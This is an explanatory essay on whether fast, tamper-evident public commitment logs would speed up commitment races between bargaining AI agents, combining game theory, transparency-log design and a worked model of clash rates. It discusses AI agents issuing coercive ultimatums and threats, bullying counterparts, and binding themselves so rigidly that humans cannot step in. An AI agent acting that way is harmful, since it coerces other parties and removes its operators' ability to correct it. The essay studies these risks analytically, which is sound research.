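# Would fast public commitment logs intensify commitment races between AI agents?

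## What are a public commitment log and a commitment race?

A public commitment log is a shared, timestamped record in which agents post what they bind themselves to do. Anyone can read it, new entries go only at the end, and nobody can alter an old one undetected. Engineers in computer security built records of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates. A commitment race happens when each agent gains by binding itself before the others do, so that all of them bind themselves earlier than is good for the group. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Both ideas apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Some of them now trade and negotiate for the people who run them. If such agents could post firm demands to a fast public log, they might have a reason to hurry, but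 they might also see each other's terms in time to avoid a fight.

### Commitment and credibility

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going loses face, and if neither swerves, both may die. Suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. Giving up an option ordinarily leaves a person worse off, but here it wins the game because the opponent now has to choose between swerving and crashing.

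In a game of chicken, a driver can try to make the other swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but this works only if the other driver sees it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes making a commitment from making it credible. An actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or would leave it much worse off. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that it will follow through. A driver who throws out the wheel unseen has a commitment without credibility, which is the worst position in the game. The best position may be credibility without a commitment, which a driver gets by fooling the other with a spare wheel.

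A simple bargaining game has the same structure. Two agents, A and B, have to divide 100 units of money. Each may post one entry that binds it to take 60 or nothing. If A posts first and B sees the entry, B can accept the remaining 40 or refuse and get nothing, so B accepts. If both bind themselves to 60, their demands add up to 120 and both get 0. If neither posts anything, they split the money evenly at a deadline.

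| | B posts nothing | B posts 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A posts nothing** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 60 |
| **A posts 60** | A 60, B 40 | A 0, B 0 |

In this game, A's gain from posting alone comes entirely from B, and the total can only stay at 100 or fall to zero. Commitments that depend on what others commit to can do better, but they need log entries that contain more than a number. The game also assumes that B prefers 40 to 0 and acts on that preference, regardless of how B came to face the choice.

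### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument that such games turn into races depends on this assumption. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, made the assumption about agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent gives no weight to how a situation arose. If A's demand has left B with 40 or 0, B takes the 40, even though A set up that choice on purpose. For the same reason, the agent is willing to set up such choices itself, as long as it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate. Kokotajlo calls such agents both cowards and bullies, and among them whoever commits first can steer whoever commits later.

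Reputation usually keeps this in check. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect the same demand tomorrow, and so has a reason to resist even if resisting is worse for them today. Kokotajlo thinks reputation can fail to prevent the problem when the stakes are high enough. He adds that repeated dealings do not rule it out, citing the folk theorem, which shows that a very wide range of outcomes in repeated games can be stable, including lopsided ones.

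Committing early lets an agent influence others that are still learning about it, but the agent gives up time to learn about the world and its counterpart and to think through what it is promising. Kokotajlo claims that the desire for influence leads agents to commit well before the point that would otherwise be best. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot. Both do well if they let it grow, but each does better by taking it one turn before the other would.

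Early commitments can then conflict even when neither side means to bully the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they adopt different textbook definitions of fair. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. In the plain 100-unit game, both rules give each side 50. But if B has no use for more than 50 units, Nash still gives each side 50, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to demanding 67 and B to demanding 50, their demands exceed the total by 17 units, and each sees the other as the aggressor.

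Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, which is a reason to doubt that they would be common among machines. Kokotajlo answers that a program can bind itself just by changing its own code, that others may find it easier to believe, that some AI bullies may be harder to punish, and that reputation may count for less among such agents. The point about reputation looks weaker where a log ties each demand to a lasting identity, because the log then also records who bullies. But an agent can also build a reputation for carrying out threats, though Hammond and colleagues point out that it loses something each time it carries one out. Some decision theorists deny that a well-designed agent would give in to a demand, or even look at it before deciding. Kokotajlo himself called his claims strong but "weakly held", and ended by saying that he was not certain the problem is a big one.

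### What a timestamp changes

In the post, Kokotajlo warns that "first" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. An agent submits to the commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses, which matters a good deal for logs.

A log orders commitments by clock time. Suppose A posts 60 at noon, and B, who last read the log a minute earlier, posts 60 ten seconds after noon. A is first in the log. In Kokotajlo's sense neither was first, because each committed without knowing of the other's commitment, so both get 0. A log can bring clock order closer to the order in which agents learn of commitments. If entries became visible at once and every agent read the log immediately before posting, the earlier entry would also be the one the other side had learned of. The remaining gap is the visibility delay, which is the time between posting an entry and others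 being able to see it, plus however long the others take to look.

The timestamp also lets both parties and any outsider agree afterwards on when an entry was posted, and a rule can depend on that time. But the timestamp doesn't record what happened before the posting. A developer may have trained an agent months earlier to take a hard line, and an agent that can read A's code may predict A's entry before A posts it.

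### How such a log works

The best-known log of this type is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Several proposals for agents copy its design, including *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft specification for logs of agents' histories.

The log's basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string (its hash) so that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry.

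Checking a long chain link by link is slow, so the operator also arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The root depends on every entry. At fixed intervals the operator signs a checkpoint, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. The registry behind *The Agent Record* issues a checkpoint every five minutes.

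Readers can then check the log with two kinds of short proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log by supplying the few neighbouring hashes a reader needs to recompute the root. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured such a proof at 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is fourteen 32-byte hashes, one for each level of the tree. A consistency proof shows that an earlier version of the log is the beginning of the current one, so the operator has not removed or reordered any of the earlier entries.

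An operator could still cheat by keeping two internally consistent logs, showing A the one in which A's demand came first and B the one in which B's did. To guard against this, witnesses independent of the operator fetch each checkpoint, check that it extends the last one they saw, countersign it, and publish the countersignature where the operator cannot write. Two agents who compare countersigned checkpoints will notice if they were shown different logs.

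An operator can still refuse an entry, and a signed receipt only helps the agent prove this later. Witnesses also fix the time of an entry only to within one checkpoint interval, so agents have to trust the operator about the order of two demands posted within the same five minutes. Agents in a race could easily dispute that order.

### How long an entry stays unseen

Certificate Transparency shows how long the visibility delay can be. When someone submits a certificate, a traditional log can return a signed timestamp at once and promise to add the entry within a "maximum merge delay". Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit certificate issuer, puts the conventional limit at 24 hours. A bargaining log with the same delay would be dangerous because A and B could each hold a valid timestamp for a demand of 60 without either finding the other's until the next day.

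Newer designs are far quicker. The Chrome team traces the long limit to a time when engineers thought building the tree was resource-intensive and expected logs to add entries in batches. It says a newer log architecture can typically keep the delay to a few seconds. In Chrome's *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs*, the team announced it would consider logs of the new type only if they keep the delay to ten seconds or less. Logs that run on software called Sunlight add the entry before they return the timestamp, which makes the effective merge delay zero, according to Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025). Blockchains fall in between: Bitcoin's design aims for a new block roughly every ten minutes, and Ethereum moved to twelve-second slots in 2022. Zhang reports a median of under 1.3 milliseconds per logged action, but for a log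 on a single machine, where no entry has to cross a network.

Even with a merge delay of zero, how soon an agent sees a new commitment depends on how often it checks the log. An agent that checks once a minute can be a minute behind.

### Recording a commitment and enforcing it

A log can prove that A posted "60 or nothing" at noon, but it does not stop A from settling for 40 a minute later. For the entry to influence B, something else has to prevent or penalize A's retreat, and B has to be able to verify that it does. This could be a deposit that A would forfeit, a court, code that A cannot change, or a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that transfers money automatically when its conditions are met. Without such a mechanism, the entry is a dated announcement backed only by A's reputation.

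Logs also differ in how they treat entries that contradict each other. A record-only log shows the order of entries and lets incompatible ones stand. If A and B have both posted 60, both demands hold and both agents get 0. A priority log enforces the earlier entry and voids the later one, so A gets 60 and B falls back to 40. This removes the clash but still rewards being first, and A no longer has to worry that B posted without seeing A's entry. A priority log is also harder to run. Someone has to decide when two entries conflict, which is easy for two numbers that add up to more than 100 and hard for two paragraphs about a fair price. The ruling also has to be enforced, either because the operator controls the money or because the agents' own code obeys it.

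Many people want AI agents to be able to make enforceable commitments, mostly for good reasons. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) identifies the inability to commit credibly as a key reason why rational parties miss deals that would benefit them all. It proposes devices such as escrow and assurance contracts (pledges that take effect only if enough others pledge too). With these, agents could fund public goods together, or agents running AI companies could promise not to build systems above some capability level without safeguards, so long as their rivals promise the same. In the short term, Chan and colleagues expect more from software than from legal threats, since it is unclear how reliably today's agents respond to such threats. One agent can write a smart contract that another can read, but the contract can't respond to events in the physical world unless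 someone connects it to a reliable source of data about them.

Chan and colleagues also list drawbacks. A user can escape a commitment built into an agent by switching the agent off. An agent that misreads its user can commit money to a project the user dislikes, and agents that cooperate well with each other may harm people outside the arrangement. Nearly all of the paper's hopeful cases are promises of the form "I will if you will", but an agent can use the same device to issue a flat ultimatum, such as the demand for 60.

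Hammond and colleagues call the power to make credible commitments "dual-use". An agent that can reliably promise to erase a secret is easier to trust with one, but ransomware also works better when the attacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files. Rigidity is a separate problem. A commitment may be believable only to the extent that no human can step in, which gives anyone who wants to be believed a reason to hand the decision to a machine. Their historical example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", the Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership were incapacitated. It deterred because it was hard to stop, but that would also have made a false alarm hard to stop. They list incompatible commitments by several actors, and with them commitment races, among the possible consequences.

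### What exists in 2026

No one seems to have specified a log for bargaining commitments, though the components exist. Most of the relevant work is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. In June 2026 it published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a general standards-track design for signed statements in verifiable logs. Many related proposals concern agents. Nearly all of these are Internet-Drafts, which individuals can submit and which expire after six months unless renewed.

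Most of these drafts record who an agent is or what it has done. *The Agent Record* covers identity, history and memory. Its maintainer reports that more than 600 agents use its registry, but this figure has not been independently checked. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, requires logs to accept five types of identity event: an agent's creation, revocation, suspension, reinstatement and deprecation. The platform signs these entries, not the agent, so an agent could not post a demand there. Hood also explicitly excludes declarations of what an agent is about to do. Sato's *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* covers such declarations. In it, an agent logs what it intends to do and why before it acts, and the entry goes to a component that supervises the agent, for later review.

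A few drafts do include terms of trade, usually once both sides have agreed. In *AGTP-Commerce* (Hood, 2026), buyer and seller each sign a record of the price and the work, and only the completed record is logged as a transaction. Sellers also publish a signed price list, which is the nearest thing to a public demand. But a seller can revise the list at any time for later deals, so the list commits it to very little. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) comes closest to enforcement, with bonds that a party loses if it breaks a contract. It awards contracts through sealed bids, which hide what a public log would show.

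The word "commitment" can mislead in these documents. In *DTL*, Phelan (2026) uses it for a standing relationship that two agents have both confirmed, and says this is not the game theorist's sense of a device that binds future choices. The draft also leaves each deployment to decide how to resolve conflicting actions, and this is the point on which a record-only log differs from a priority log.

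No published study appears to have tested how a log affects a commitment race. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) finds that researchers have mostly evaluated agents on offers that bind nobody until the other side accepts, and seldom on step-by-step bargaining under binding commitments. The nearest evidence comes from *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), in which AI agents negotiated contracts before playing a game and the same agent always opened. When they bargained over points, the opener got around 60% even on boards that gave it no advantage. When they traded the game's tiles instead, the split was nearly even. The result hints at an advantage to going first, but opening a negotiation is a much weaker move than posting an irrevocable demand, so it remains unclear how a log would affect a race.

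### Four things "intensify" can mean

Someone who asks whether a log would intensify a race may be worried about any of four outcomes, and they need not move together.

The worry may be about clashes. In the 100-unit game, a clash destroys all 100 units, so even a small rise in how often both agents bind themselves to 60 causes large losses.

Intensifying a race could also mean that agents commit earlier, after less thought. Suppose that another buyer has offered B 45, and A doesn't know. A hurries to commit publicly to demanding 60, which leaves 40 for B, so B walks away and A gets nothing. If A had spent an hour enquiring, it would have known to keep quiet and take its 50 at the deadline. Counting clashes between commitments would miss this loss, because only A made one. Kokotajlo was most concerned about this kind of harm.

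Agents also spend money to be fast. The winner of the race gets 60 and the loser 40, so each has reason to spend up to 20 on faster software or a server nearer the log. If both spend the same amount, neither gets ahead and the money is wasted.

Finally, the splits may become more unequal. A 60-40 split wastes nothing and may not matter much in a single deal. But over a thousand deals in which the same agent is always faster, that agent gets 60,000 and the other gets 40,000. This can happen without the two ever clashing, if the slower agent always sees the faster one's entry in time and gives way.

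## Does making commitments visible reward whoever commits first?

An agent that posts first gains only if the slower agent sees the entry in time and gives way. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give his two conditions for a commitment to benefit whoever makes it, which are that it be irreversible and that it reach the rival reliably. A public log helps a commitment reach the rival but does not make it irreversible.

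In the 100-unit game, the value of posting depends on how likely B is to see the entry before acting. Suppose B demands 60 whenever it sees nothing on the log. If A posts a demand for 60, A gets 60 when B sees the entry and 0 when B misses it. If A doesn't post, B posts its own demand and A gets 40. Posting is therefore better for A only if B sees entries in time more than two times in three. A averages 30 by posting if B sees half of the entries in time and 59.4 if B sees 99 in 100, so better visibility can make an early demand worthwhile.

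### Bagwell's argument

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the first mover can lose its entire gain if the channel revealing its commitment is even slightly unreliable.

In Huck and Müller's version of his example, two firms choose how much to produce. The leader chooses first, and the follower chooses after receiving a report of the leader's choice. The report has a small probability of being wrong. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

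| | Follower produces little | Follower produces the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader produces the normal amount** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the report is always accurate, the leader produces a lot. The follower then does best by producing little, which earns it 2.40 instead of 0.80, and the leader earns 4.80. If the leader had produced the normal amount, the follower would have done the same and the leader would have earned 3.20.

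Now suppose the report is wrong once in a hundred times, and both firms expect the leader to produce a lot. A follower that is sure of this will treat a report of "normal" as an error and produce little anyway. The leader could then earn 6.40 by switching to the normal amount, so it would not produce a lot as expected. The only consistent expectation is that both firms produce the normal amount and the follower ignores the report, just as if they had chosen at the same moment. The leader earns 3.20 and gains nothing by going first. This holds for any error rate above zero, because a follower that is certain what the leader will do ignores even a very accurate report.

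Bagwell considered mainly pure strategies, in which each player chooses one action with certainty. Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that his conclusion depends on this restriction. If players can randomize, his game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect reports, as long as the noise is small.

In the table's game with a 1% error rate, the leader in this equilibrium produces a lot 99% of the time and the normal amount 1% of the time. A report of "normal" is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower does equally well with either response. It produces the normal amount after about half of these reports, which is just enough to stop the leader from producing the normal amount more often. The leader earns 4.78 on average, compared with 4.80 with perfect reports, and still earns 4.60 at a 10% error rate. Van Damme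 and Hurkens also propose a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, and it selects this one.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to games with several leaders and followers. Except in special cases where the payoffs happen to balance, a small amount of noise leaves at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately unchanged.

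Noise affects the 100-unit game differently from the output game. Bagwell shows that a small error rate leaves the same pure equilibria as simultaneous choice, and the 100-unit game has two. In one, A posts 60 and B takes 40. In the other, B posts 60 and A takes 40, even though A could go first. The second equilibrium requires B to dismiss any report that A posted 60 as a mistake. B could not reasonably do that with perfect reports, because it would be knowingly choosing 0 over 40. With noise, B can reasonably disbelieve the report, so A can no longer count on getting 60 by committing first.

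A signed log removes most of that excuse. In Bagwell's model, errors run in both directions, so the follower can receive a report of something the leader never did. With digital signatures, B may miss a real entry but will practically never see a forged one. Any entry it sees is proof, and if B wants the best result for itself, it has to act on that entry. In the output game, if 1% of entries went unseen and none were false, a leader that produced a lot would average at least 4.77, whatever the follower did when it saw no entry.

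B can still doubt whether the entry binds A. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) studied games in which others can observe only some aspects of a player's behaviour. He started from security games, where a defender commits to a random pattern of patrols and an attacker watches long enough to learn the pattern. A bargaining log also allows only partial observation, because B can see the demand for 60 but may not see a side agreement that would release A from it.

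### When looking has a price

A follower may have to use some resources to find out what the leader did. For an AI agent, these might be a fee or the time and computing needed to fetch and interpret entries. Even a small requirement of this kind causes the same problem as a small error. If the follower is sure the leader will produce a lot, it has no reason to check, and if it never checks, the leader has no reason to produce a lot.

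Felix Várdy showed in a 2004 paper that in pure strategies any cost of looking, however small, destroys the whole value of commitment, but that a mixed equilibrium preserves it in full. Suppose looking costs 0.08 in the table's game. In the mixed equilibrium, the leader produces the normal amount 5% of the time, so looking is worth exactly 0.08 to the follower. The follower looks half the time and otherwise produces little without looking. The leader then earns 4.80 on average from either choice, as much as it would if looking were free.

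The mixed equilibrium depends on the kind of game. Morgan and Várdy's later paper, *The Fragility of Commitment*, shows that in many standard models of firms competing on quantity or price, a small observation cost brings payoffs down to what they would be if the follower could see nothing. Firms in these models choose from a continuous range, and for any given chance that the follower looks, the leader usually has a single best quantity. The follower can predict that quantity, so it stops looking. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, for example if they make mistakes but make costly ones less often.

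The cost of observing a commitment also affects how much committing first is worth. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, compared contests, where the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader has made, with tournaments, where it can pay to see how effective that effort was, which depends partly on luck. Any observation cost destroys the value of commitment in the contest, but a small enough cost leaves it intact in the tournament. This is because the follower can work out the leader's effort without looking, but not the effect of luck. By the same reasoning, B has little reason to pay to read a demand it could have predicted, and more reason if the demand reflects something only A knows.

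In Pelosse's (2024) *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the follower chooses how precise a signal of the leader's move to buy. This game has an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment, and the leader earns more than in the standard game, where the follower sees the move perfectly.

A free, exact and public record removes both the noise and the fee that weaken the first mover's position. It should therefore restore the reward for going first in games where the rival's best answer to a firm demand is to retreat. The effect is stronger still if the rival is programmed to check the log before every offer. Checking protects the rival from clashing with a demand it hadn't seen, but it also lets a faster agent count on its demand being seen. One response is to commit to not looking, and Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, found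 that laboratory bargainers did learn to do this, though slowly.

### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998, using the payoffs in the table. They split 120 economics students into three groups of 40. Each student played five rounds, always as leader or always as follower, and never met the same opponent twice. Reports of the leader's choice were always true in one group, false 1% of the time in another and false 10% of the time in the third. In the two groups with errors, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or a false report on the outside. Another 22 students later played ten rounds at the 10% error rate.

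| Chance of a false report | Leaders producing a lot, first round | Leaders producing a lot, last round | Plays ending in the leader's preferred equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% |

Under Bagwell's pure equilibrium, the last column would be zero for every group with errors. His result fits only the first round at a 10% error rate, when most leaders did not commit. More of them committed with practice. Oddly, leaders with perfect reports used their advantage less than those with a 1% error rate. Huck and Müller suspect that the students with perfect reports had understood the game by the second round and got bored.

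The followers' behavior explains the result. In the groups with errors, followers received 212 reports that the leader had produced a lot, and they answered with the normal amount only 16 times, or 7.5%. Followers who knew for certain that the leader had produced a lot answered with the normal amount 10.4% of the time. The followers in the groups with errors treated a fallible report as a fact, and the leaders learned that they could rely on this. The published article, also titled *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

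Morgan and Várdy (2004) ran the matching experiment on observation costs, in which followers could pay a fee to see the leader's choice exactly. Commitment kept most of its value when the fee was small and lost it when the fee was large. The players did not behave as either equilibrium predicts. Followers looked less often as the fee rose, whereas in the mixed equilibrium above they look half the time whatever the fee.

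I would rely more on these experiments than on the pure-strategy theory to predict how agents behave if they take log entries at face value, which is the obvious way to build them. The experiments are a weaker guide to hard bargaining, because Huck and Müller kept fairness from being a major factor by choosing payoffs that never gave the two players equal amounts. The 100-unit game allows an even split, so a demand for 60 is visibly greedy. Some people would rather lose 40 than reward that demand, and an agent trained on human behaviour might do the same.

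### Games in which it pays to go second

Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that, between two similar firms, the firm that commits first does better than the other when an aggressive move makes the rival back off, and worse when the rival's best reply is to move in the same direction. Price competition is usually the second case, because a seller that sees a rival charge more can charge more itself.

Suppose two AI agents sell the same kind of translation service and have no costs. Each sells four jobs a day if their prices match, and gains or loses one job for every dollar its price is below or above the other's. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $4, sell four jobs and earn $16. If one can first commit to a price on a public log, its best price is $6. The other then charges $5, sells five jobs and earns $25, while the first sells three and earns $18.

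Posting a price first is better than not posting at all, but going second is better still, so each agent would like the other to commit first. If both hold out until the last moment, they are back at 16. A faster log would not start a race here, but it may make waiting more tempting, since the second agent can read the first one's price as soon as it appears. The log also harms buyers, who pay 43 instead of 32 for the same eight jobs.

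Moving first can also give away information. *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) models a leader whose output reveals its private information about demand. The leader cuts output to make demand look weak, but the follower can nearly always work out the truth and, over a wide range of conditions, ends up better off.

Agents that divide a fixed sum or claim a limited stock, such as delivery slots or computing capacity, have a reason to hurry, because once one of them has secured a large share, the others do best to accept what is left. Agents that post prices for similar services have a reason to wait, as do agents bargaining over something whose value only one of them knows. The same two agents may race to reserve capacity in the morning and wait for each other's price list in the afternoon. Even for people, these predictions about timing call for some caution,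 because there is little support for them in experiments that let players choose when to move.

### When both sides commit in public

Diplomats have long made demands in public. A head of government who promises voters a certain concession suffers politically if she returns without it, and this gives her leverage over the other side. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar modelled the practice in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005). When only one negotiator commits, that negotiator gains. When both can commit and would be hurt about equally by backing down, they end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by making high public demands, but when both do so, the talks cannot satisfy them and both are worse off. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason for holding negotiations in secret.

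The 100-unit game gives the same result if an agent that has posted 60 can settle for less but forfeits half a unit for every unit it falls short. This assumes that the two agents always settle on the Nash bargaining solution.

| | B posts nothing | B posts 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A posts nothing** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 60 |
| **A posts 60** | A 60, B 40 | A 45, B 45 |

Only the last cell has changed from the original game. If both agents post 60, they split the money evenly and each forfeits 5. Posting is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, since 60 beats 50 and 45 beats 40. B therefore still does better by posting after reading A's entry, so A gains nothing by being first. Both agents post, and both end up worse off than without the log. How firmly an entry binds therefore matters as much as how fast it becomes visible. An unbreakable commitment gives the advantage to whichever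 agent posts first, while a commitment backed by a modest deposit gives every agent a reason to post, even after others have done so.

The diplomatic model assumes that leaders are penalized for backing down. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the conventional view that compromise damages leaders' reputations, and tests how they can make concessions without losing support at home. If they often can, public demands give diplomats less leverage than the model predicts. An agent that has staked money on its log entry has no comparable way out, because the amount it forfeits doesn't depend on how well it explains itself.

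## Does a faster log cause more clashes?

A clash can happen when each agent commits before seeing what the other did. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between AI systems, describes such a case in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs compete for the same resource. Each can bind its successor to a demand for 60% of it, but can verify what the other has done only after a delay. Both may then lock in 60% before either knows about the other's commitment.

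This seems to favor the fastest log available. Suppose A and B have ten minutes to reach a deal in the 100-unit game. Each picks a random moment to post a demand for 60, but gives way if it has already seen the other's entry. They clash if they post within one visibility delay of each other. This happens 19% of the time with a one-minute delay, 3.3% with a ten-second delay, and 0.3% with a one-second delay.

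But agents that care about the outcome wouldn't commit at random times. Better visibility also makes an early demand more worthwhile, for B as much as for A. Whether a faster log causes more clashes depends on whether this stronger incentive to demand early outweighs the shorter delay.

### A race in rounds

A small model can illustrate this with numbers, though nobody has measured its percentages in real negotiations. The model divides the time before the deadline into rounds, each as long as the visibility delay. In each round, A and B decide at the same moment whether to post a demand for 60. If only one posts, the other sees the entry before the next round, concedes and takes 40. If both post, they clash and both get 0, because the record-only log lets both demands stand. If neither has posted by the deadline, they split the money evenly.

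In a single round, if A knew that B would hold back, A would post and get 60 instead of 50. If A knew that B would post, A would hold back and get 40 instead of 0. Since the two agents are in identical positions, we can suppose that both post with the same probability p. Each would leave its choice to chance only if both choices were equally good. Posting earns 60 × (1 − p) on average, and holding back earns 40 × p + 50 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is 20%, which game theorists call a symmetric mixed equilibrium. Each agent then earns 48 on average. They clash 4% of the time, and neither posts 64% of the time.

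With two rounds, holding back in the first is worth slightly less. If neither agent posts, they don't get 50 each but go on to a last round worth 48 each. They have less to lose by posting, so each posts with a probability of 23%. The same reasoning works for any number of rounds. Write V(n) for what each agent expects with n rounds left, so that V(0) is 50. Then

V(n) = 2400 / (100 − V(n − 1))

where 2400 is 60 × 40. The two agents receive 100 between them unless they clash, so the chance of a clash over the whole race is 1 − V(n)/50. For a ten-minute negotiation, this gives the following results.

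| Visibility delay | Rounds | Chance that an agent posts in the first round | Each agent expects | Chance of a clash | Chance that nobody posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 20% | 48.0 | 4% | 64% |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 23% | 46.2 | 7.7% | 38% |
| 2 minutes | 5 | 29% | 42.3 | 15% | 5% |
| 1 minute | 10 | 33% | 40.3 | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1 second | 600 | 33% | 40.0 | 20% | almost 0 |

In this model, a faster log causes more clashes, up to a limit of 20%. The limit exists because either agent can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 40 by never posting. At that limit, competition has eliminated the whole advantage of going first.

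Nearly all of the increase comes from the first ten rounds. Reducing the delay from ten minutes to one minute raises the risk from 4% to 19%, and reducing it from one minute to one second adds less than one percentage point. The negotiation would last about one round on a blockchain with Bitcoin's ten-minute blocks. It would last 50 rounds on one with Ethereum's twelve-second slots, by which point the risk has already reached its limit. The log sets the length of a round only if the agents can keep up with it. If they need a minute to read an entry and decide what to do, a one-second log gives them ten rounds, not 600. An operator could lengthen the rounds by publishing entries in batches.

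A fast log also makes agents commit earlier. With many rounds left, there is a 5/9 chance that at least one agent posts in any given round, so the race lasts 1.8 rounds on average. On a log with one-second rounds, a negotiation that could have taken ten minutes is usually over in about two seconds.

The same pattern appears in a 1985 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole on two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. They argued that the rivalry makes adoption happen so early that the first firm ends up no better off than the second. Their model used continuous time and an unusual kind of strategy, which left open whether a game played in ordinary steps would behave the same way. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, proved that it does. However time is divided into steps, the game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium (allowing for players who may change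 their plans as they go), and as the steps get shorter, its results approach those of Fudenberg and Tirole. Putting 60, 40 and 0 into Steg's formulas gives the recursion above and a posting probability of one third on a very fast log. That probability is the gain from going first instead of second (20) divided by what the first agent loses if the other posts too (60).

The size of the demand matters more than the speed of the log. If the agents could post 80 instead of 60, they would clash 36% of the time with one round and 60% of the time with very many rounds. In general, as the number of rounds grows, the percentage of clashes approaches the number of units by which the two demands together exceed 100.

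### If nobody commits

The table assumes that the agents split the deal evenly if neither posts. If the deal instead expires at the deadline and both get nothing, holding back is much less attractive. In a single round, each agent then posts with a probability of 60%, so they clash 36% of the time and let the deal expire 16% of the time.

| Rounds | Chance of a clash if the fallback is an even split | Chance of a clash if the fallback is nothing |
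|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 36% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 32% |
| 5 | 15% | 24% |
| 10 | 19% | 20.5% |
| Very many | 20% | 20% |

With no fallback, more rounds reduce clashes. An agent that holds back in one round has another chance to post, or to be offered 40, so it has less reason to gamble on posting immediately.

The result is similar if there is no deadline but the deal loses value over time. Suppose every payoff shrinks by 10% with each round in which nobody posts. Each agent then posts in a given round with about 42% probability, and the race ends in a clash about 26% of the time. If the rounds are a tenth as long, so that the deal loses about 1% in each, the clash risk falls to about 21%. It approaches 20% as the rounds shorten further.

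In the version with a deadline, a faster log neither helps nor harms the agents if each can count on a fallback of 40 units at the deadline, the same amount it would get by conceding. They would then expect 40 on average however many rounds there were. A faster log harms them if the fallback is better than that and helps them if it is worse. It would probably harm two agents renewing a supply contract that otherwise continues on its old terms, and probably help two agents haggling over computing time that goes to waste if nobody uses it tonight.

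### Commitments that may fail

In the model, an entry always binds, and an agent that sees one always gives way. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the first formal model of Schelling's ideas about commitment in bargaining, allows commitments to fail. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford's bargainers announce their demands simultaneously, without knowing how costly it will be to retreat from them. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer privately learns its own cost, which is either zero or more than the whole sum at stake. A bargainer with the high cost is stuck with its demand, while one with no cost may back down.

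Crawford found that some risk of disagreement is unavoidable when commitments are weak, meaning that each side is unlikely to get stuck with its demand. In Dutta's version, this is true whenever the chance of getting stuck is below one half. Whatever that chance is, there is also an equilibrium in which the two sides make incompatible demands and fail to agree whenever both get stuck.

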